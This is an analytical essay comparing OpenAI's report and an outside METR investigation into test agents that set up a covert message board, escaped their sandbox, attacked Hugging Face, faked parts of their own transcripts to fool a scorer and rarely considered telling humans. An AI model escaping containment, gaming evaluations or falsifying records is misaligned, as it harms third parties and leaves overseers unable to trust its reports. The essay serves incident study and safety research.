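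The technical report also describes warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs. It says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board at the time or understand how much the messages mattered.

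Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about a message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge about a week later did not. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach them. It accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Its account is least complete on the missed warnings, even though better communication between teams might have prevented the intrusion without any change to the model.

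### Answers or the scorer

Early press accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said that the models hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. In its technical report, OpenAI also said that the models attempted to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

When the agents reached this conclusion, they already had the answers to their tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But their instructions told them to use one particular weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer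 would read their transcripts to check the method. They therefore needed a way to make their answers look legitimate, and hoped that records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them what the scorer looked for.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

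| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 had one of the leading motives and 89 had the other, so at least 86 must have had both. The claim about the main motive is based on a further classification, which put the scorer first for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records first for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. They also point out that the two motives were hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

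OpenAI comes close to their view in one passage of its summary. It says that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. It adds that this was pointless, because its own version of the scorer never checked an agent's method, so any agent with the correct flag could have submitted it and passed.

The motive a report names affects what a developer should do next. If the agents were after answers, the developer can hide the answers better, but this would do little to stop an agent that already has its answer and wants to disguise where it came from. The intrusion also seems to have depended partly on a false belief about the scorer, which the agents' instructions encouraged. Without that belief, many of the agents would probably have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. The belief is therefore a cause of the intrusion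 but not of the cheating, so a report has to specify which one it is explaining.

The evidence for all these motives is what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which can leave out influences that training has built in. Only 21 of the 100 agents wrote about helping others. But OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, which could have made agents quicker to join in even if they didn't give it as a reason. One agent mentioned two of the causes on OpenAI's list in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

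### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer about this period, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. Their scope excluded the message boards that agents had set up during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned changes.

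Within these limits, they gave the fullest account of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some took on work that could only help others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did so. Some wrote that they had no way to tell a human, though they had not looked for one.

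The scope also determined which causes could appear in the report. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's messages. Wijk and colleagues mention this but say investigating it was out of scope. The lack of findings about training is therefore no evidence that training was unimportant. They list what they excluded, so a careful reader won't make that mistake, but someone who reads only a news summary easily could.

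The findings changed as the investigators got more evidence. They began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and ended it with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators reported the gap, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts. They finished with about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They discovered only on their third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts. If they had stopped a week earlier, their account would have left this out.

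Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

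They couldn't run the main model either, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. So they couldn't repeat the event with one factor changed. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, for instance, whether agents running the same model would have left Hugging Face alone if all their tasks had been solvable.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the outside report. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the outside report, so the investigators had to paraphrase the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. According to Wijk and colleagues, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

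Including that statement is better than omitting it, because readers then know where to be careful. But it covers only conclusions about the seven questions. Information about training might matter a great deal for explaining why the agents behaved as they did, even if it matters little for describing what they wrote in July.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

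### Criticisms and replies

Much of the early criticism was about how little OpenAI had disclosed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing its review. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins was harsher, calling OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

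All three complaints predate the August reports, which addressed some of them. The technical report has a detailed timeline and admits that OpenAI missed chances to respond earlier, which a report written purely for publicity would probably have left out. Wijk and colleagues quote enough reasoning to show how agents justified joining the attack. But people outside the company still can't study the transcripts themselves, so Delangue got only part of what he asked for.

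The reports also leave out the exact wording of the agents' instructions. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended weakness, but don't quote them. The wording matters because OpenAI discusses the agents' persistence under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". A reader would want to know whether an agent could report that its task was impossible, and what it was told about systems outside the test. If the instructions gave agents no way to stop, other developers could fix the same fault in their own tests in an afternoon. The omission therefore fails the test for harmlessness, because knowing the wording could change what readers do.

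The paraphrase does answer the question most people had, which was whether anybody had told the agents to attack outside systems. The investigators say the agents' original instructions were to complete ExploitGym tasks. Publishing the full text might reveal details of how OpenAI runs its tests, but OpenAI could have published only the sentences about permitted methods and about giving up.

A similar objection applies to the narrow scope. An outside check is most valuable where the company has the strongest interest in the answer, as it does with the missed warnings. OpenAI could reply that a short investigation had to be narrow to be finished, and that the company gave the investigators more data each time they showed that something was missing. That is a good reason to begin with the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why nobody from outside should examine the company's response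 later.

### A security failure or an alignment failure

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the event as a "security incident during model evaluation". By August it was drawing separate lessons for security, where a failure is a fault in the barriers that should contain a system, and for alignment, where a failure is a fault in what the system tries to do.

Each of these faults was necessary, since the agents would not have entered Hugging Face if they had never tried to break the barriers or if the barriers had held. As with the deleted database, we can't use that dependence to decide which kind of failure the intrusion "really" was.

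On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared password and blocked the routes that agents had used to take over the package server. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route. Closing one gap did not help for long, because the agents went on looking for others. This seems to support blaming alignment. But someone who blames security can reply that OpenAI had closed only the gaps it knew about, when it needed several independent barriers, so that the others would hold if one failed. OpenAI now recommends such barriers.

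Counting the two faults separately also hides a connection between them. According to the technical report, the main model was in training during the period when agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access. The same weak barriers therefore gave the model opportunities to learn that looking for a way out could be useful. If it did learn this, the security failure of May and June helped to cause the alignment failure of July. A report that named only the model's behaviour or only the software flaws would miss this connection.

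The most useful cause to name depends on who is reading. Hugging Face can't retrain OpenAI's models, but it can correct flaws in its own software and look for leaked passwords. A company that plans to use a similar model has more reason to ask about alignment, since that model may have the same habits and won't be running behind OpenAI's barriers. Those habits also depend on the setting. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that attacks on outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the one that led the attack.

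Calling the problem a security incident may also have made the response worse. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with passwords and server settings. In its summary, OpenAI says nobody had yet understood what the message board meant for containment and alignment, so the tests started again with the same model. OpenAI has since concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing incident categories. It plans to specify which teams must take part in the response and who can stop a test.

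### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR had published its own idea of an independent investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The aim is to find out what agents tend to do, and why, after an incident in which they acted against their developer's intentions. Wijk and colleagues say that six of their seven questions resemble ones in that proposal, and they list three topics from it that they did not cover:

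- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how the developer could correct it

The last of these comes closest to what most people mean by a root cause. To answer it, investigators would need training records and earlier versions of the model, and would have to run experiments as well as read transcripts. A developer has good reason to hesitate to share those records, because they contain its most valuable trade secrets. It could still let investigators work on its premises and review what they publish, as OpenAI did in August.

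Answering the question about other circumstances would also require experiments. The question matters because the agents held back in at least one case. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. One case can't show whether agents would usually refuse to deceive people, but investigators who could run the model might find out.

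The August investigation shows that the proposal is practical, but also how much depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and could remove passages. It repeatedly gave the investigators more than it had first offered, but another developer could follow the same procedure and give them less.

### Where the reports really disagree

The causes in the table differ mostly because the reports address different questions. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI mishandled the warnings, so they say nothing about it. Different questions can even make two true statements look contradictory. In its lessons for security, OpenAI says that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, while Wijk and colleagues say that the agents never achieved their goal. OpenAI is describing how far the agents got into protected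 systems, whereas the goal Wijk and colleagues mean is a general method of fooling the scorer, which the agents had not found by 13 July.

The reports also differ because they drew on different evidence. OpenAI could compare the July runs with months of training, so it could see that some of the behaviour had been growing. Wijk and colleagues had only a few days of activity, but they could trace messages between hundreds of agents and reconstruct which agents had influenced which others.

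The two sides disagree about motive less than it seems. Both agree that agents wanted solutions and studied the scorer, but they disagree about which mattered more. OpenAI's two documents also give the scorer different amounts of attention. People could help settle this by carefully reading a random sample of the 100 transcripts, provided they decided beforehand how to classify an agent that wanted another agent's records.

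The reports conflict more sharply about the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The cases they found were all small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. In the technical report, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors receive. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the two for the 96 cases. The answer matters because OpenAI plans to rely more heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

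OpenAI's description of the intrusion as an "outlier scenario" is also hard to reconcile with the evidence, including its own. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Wijk and colleagues add that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least then, and that agents from other companies have done so too. An attack on this scale was unusual, but none of the three events in OpenAI's "rare and unexpected confluence" was rare in these tests. A developer that treats these causes as a coincidence will have less reason to look for them in its next test.
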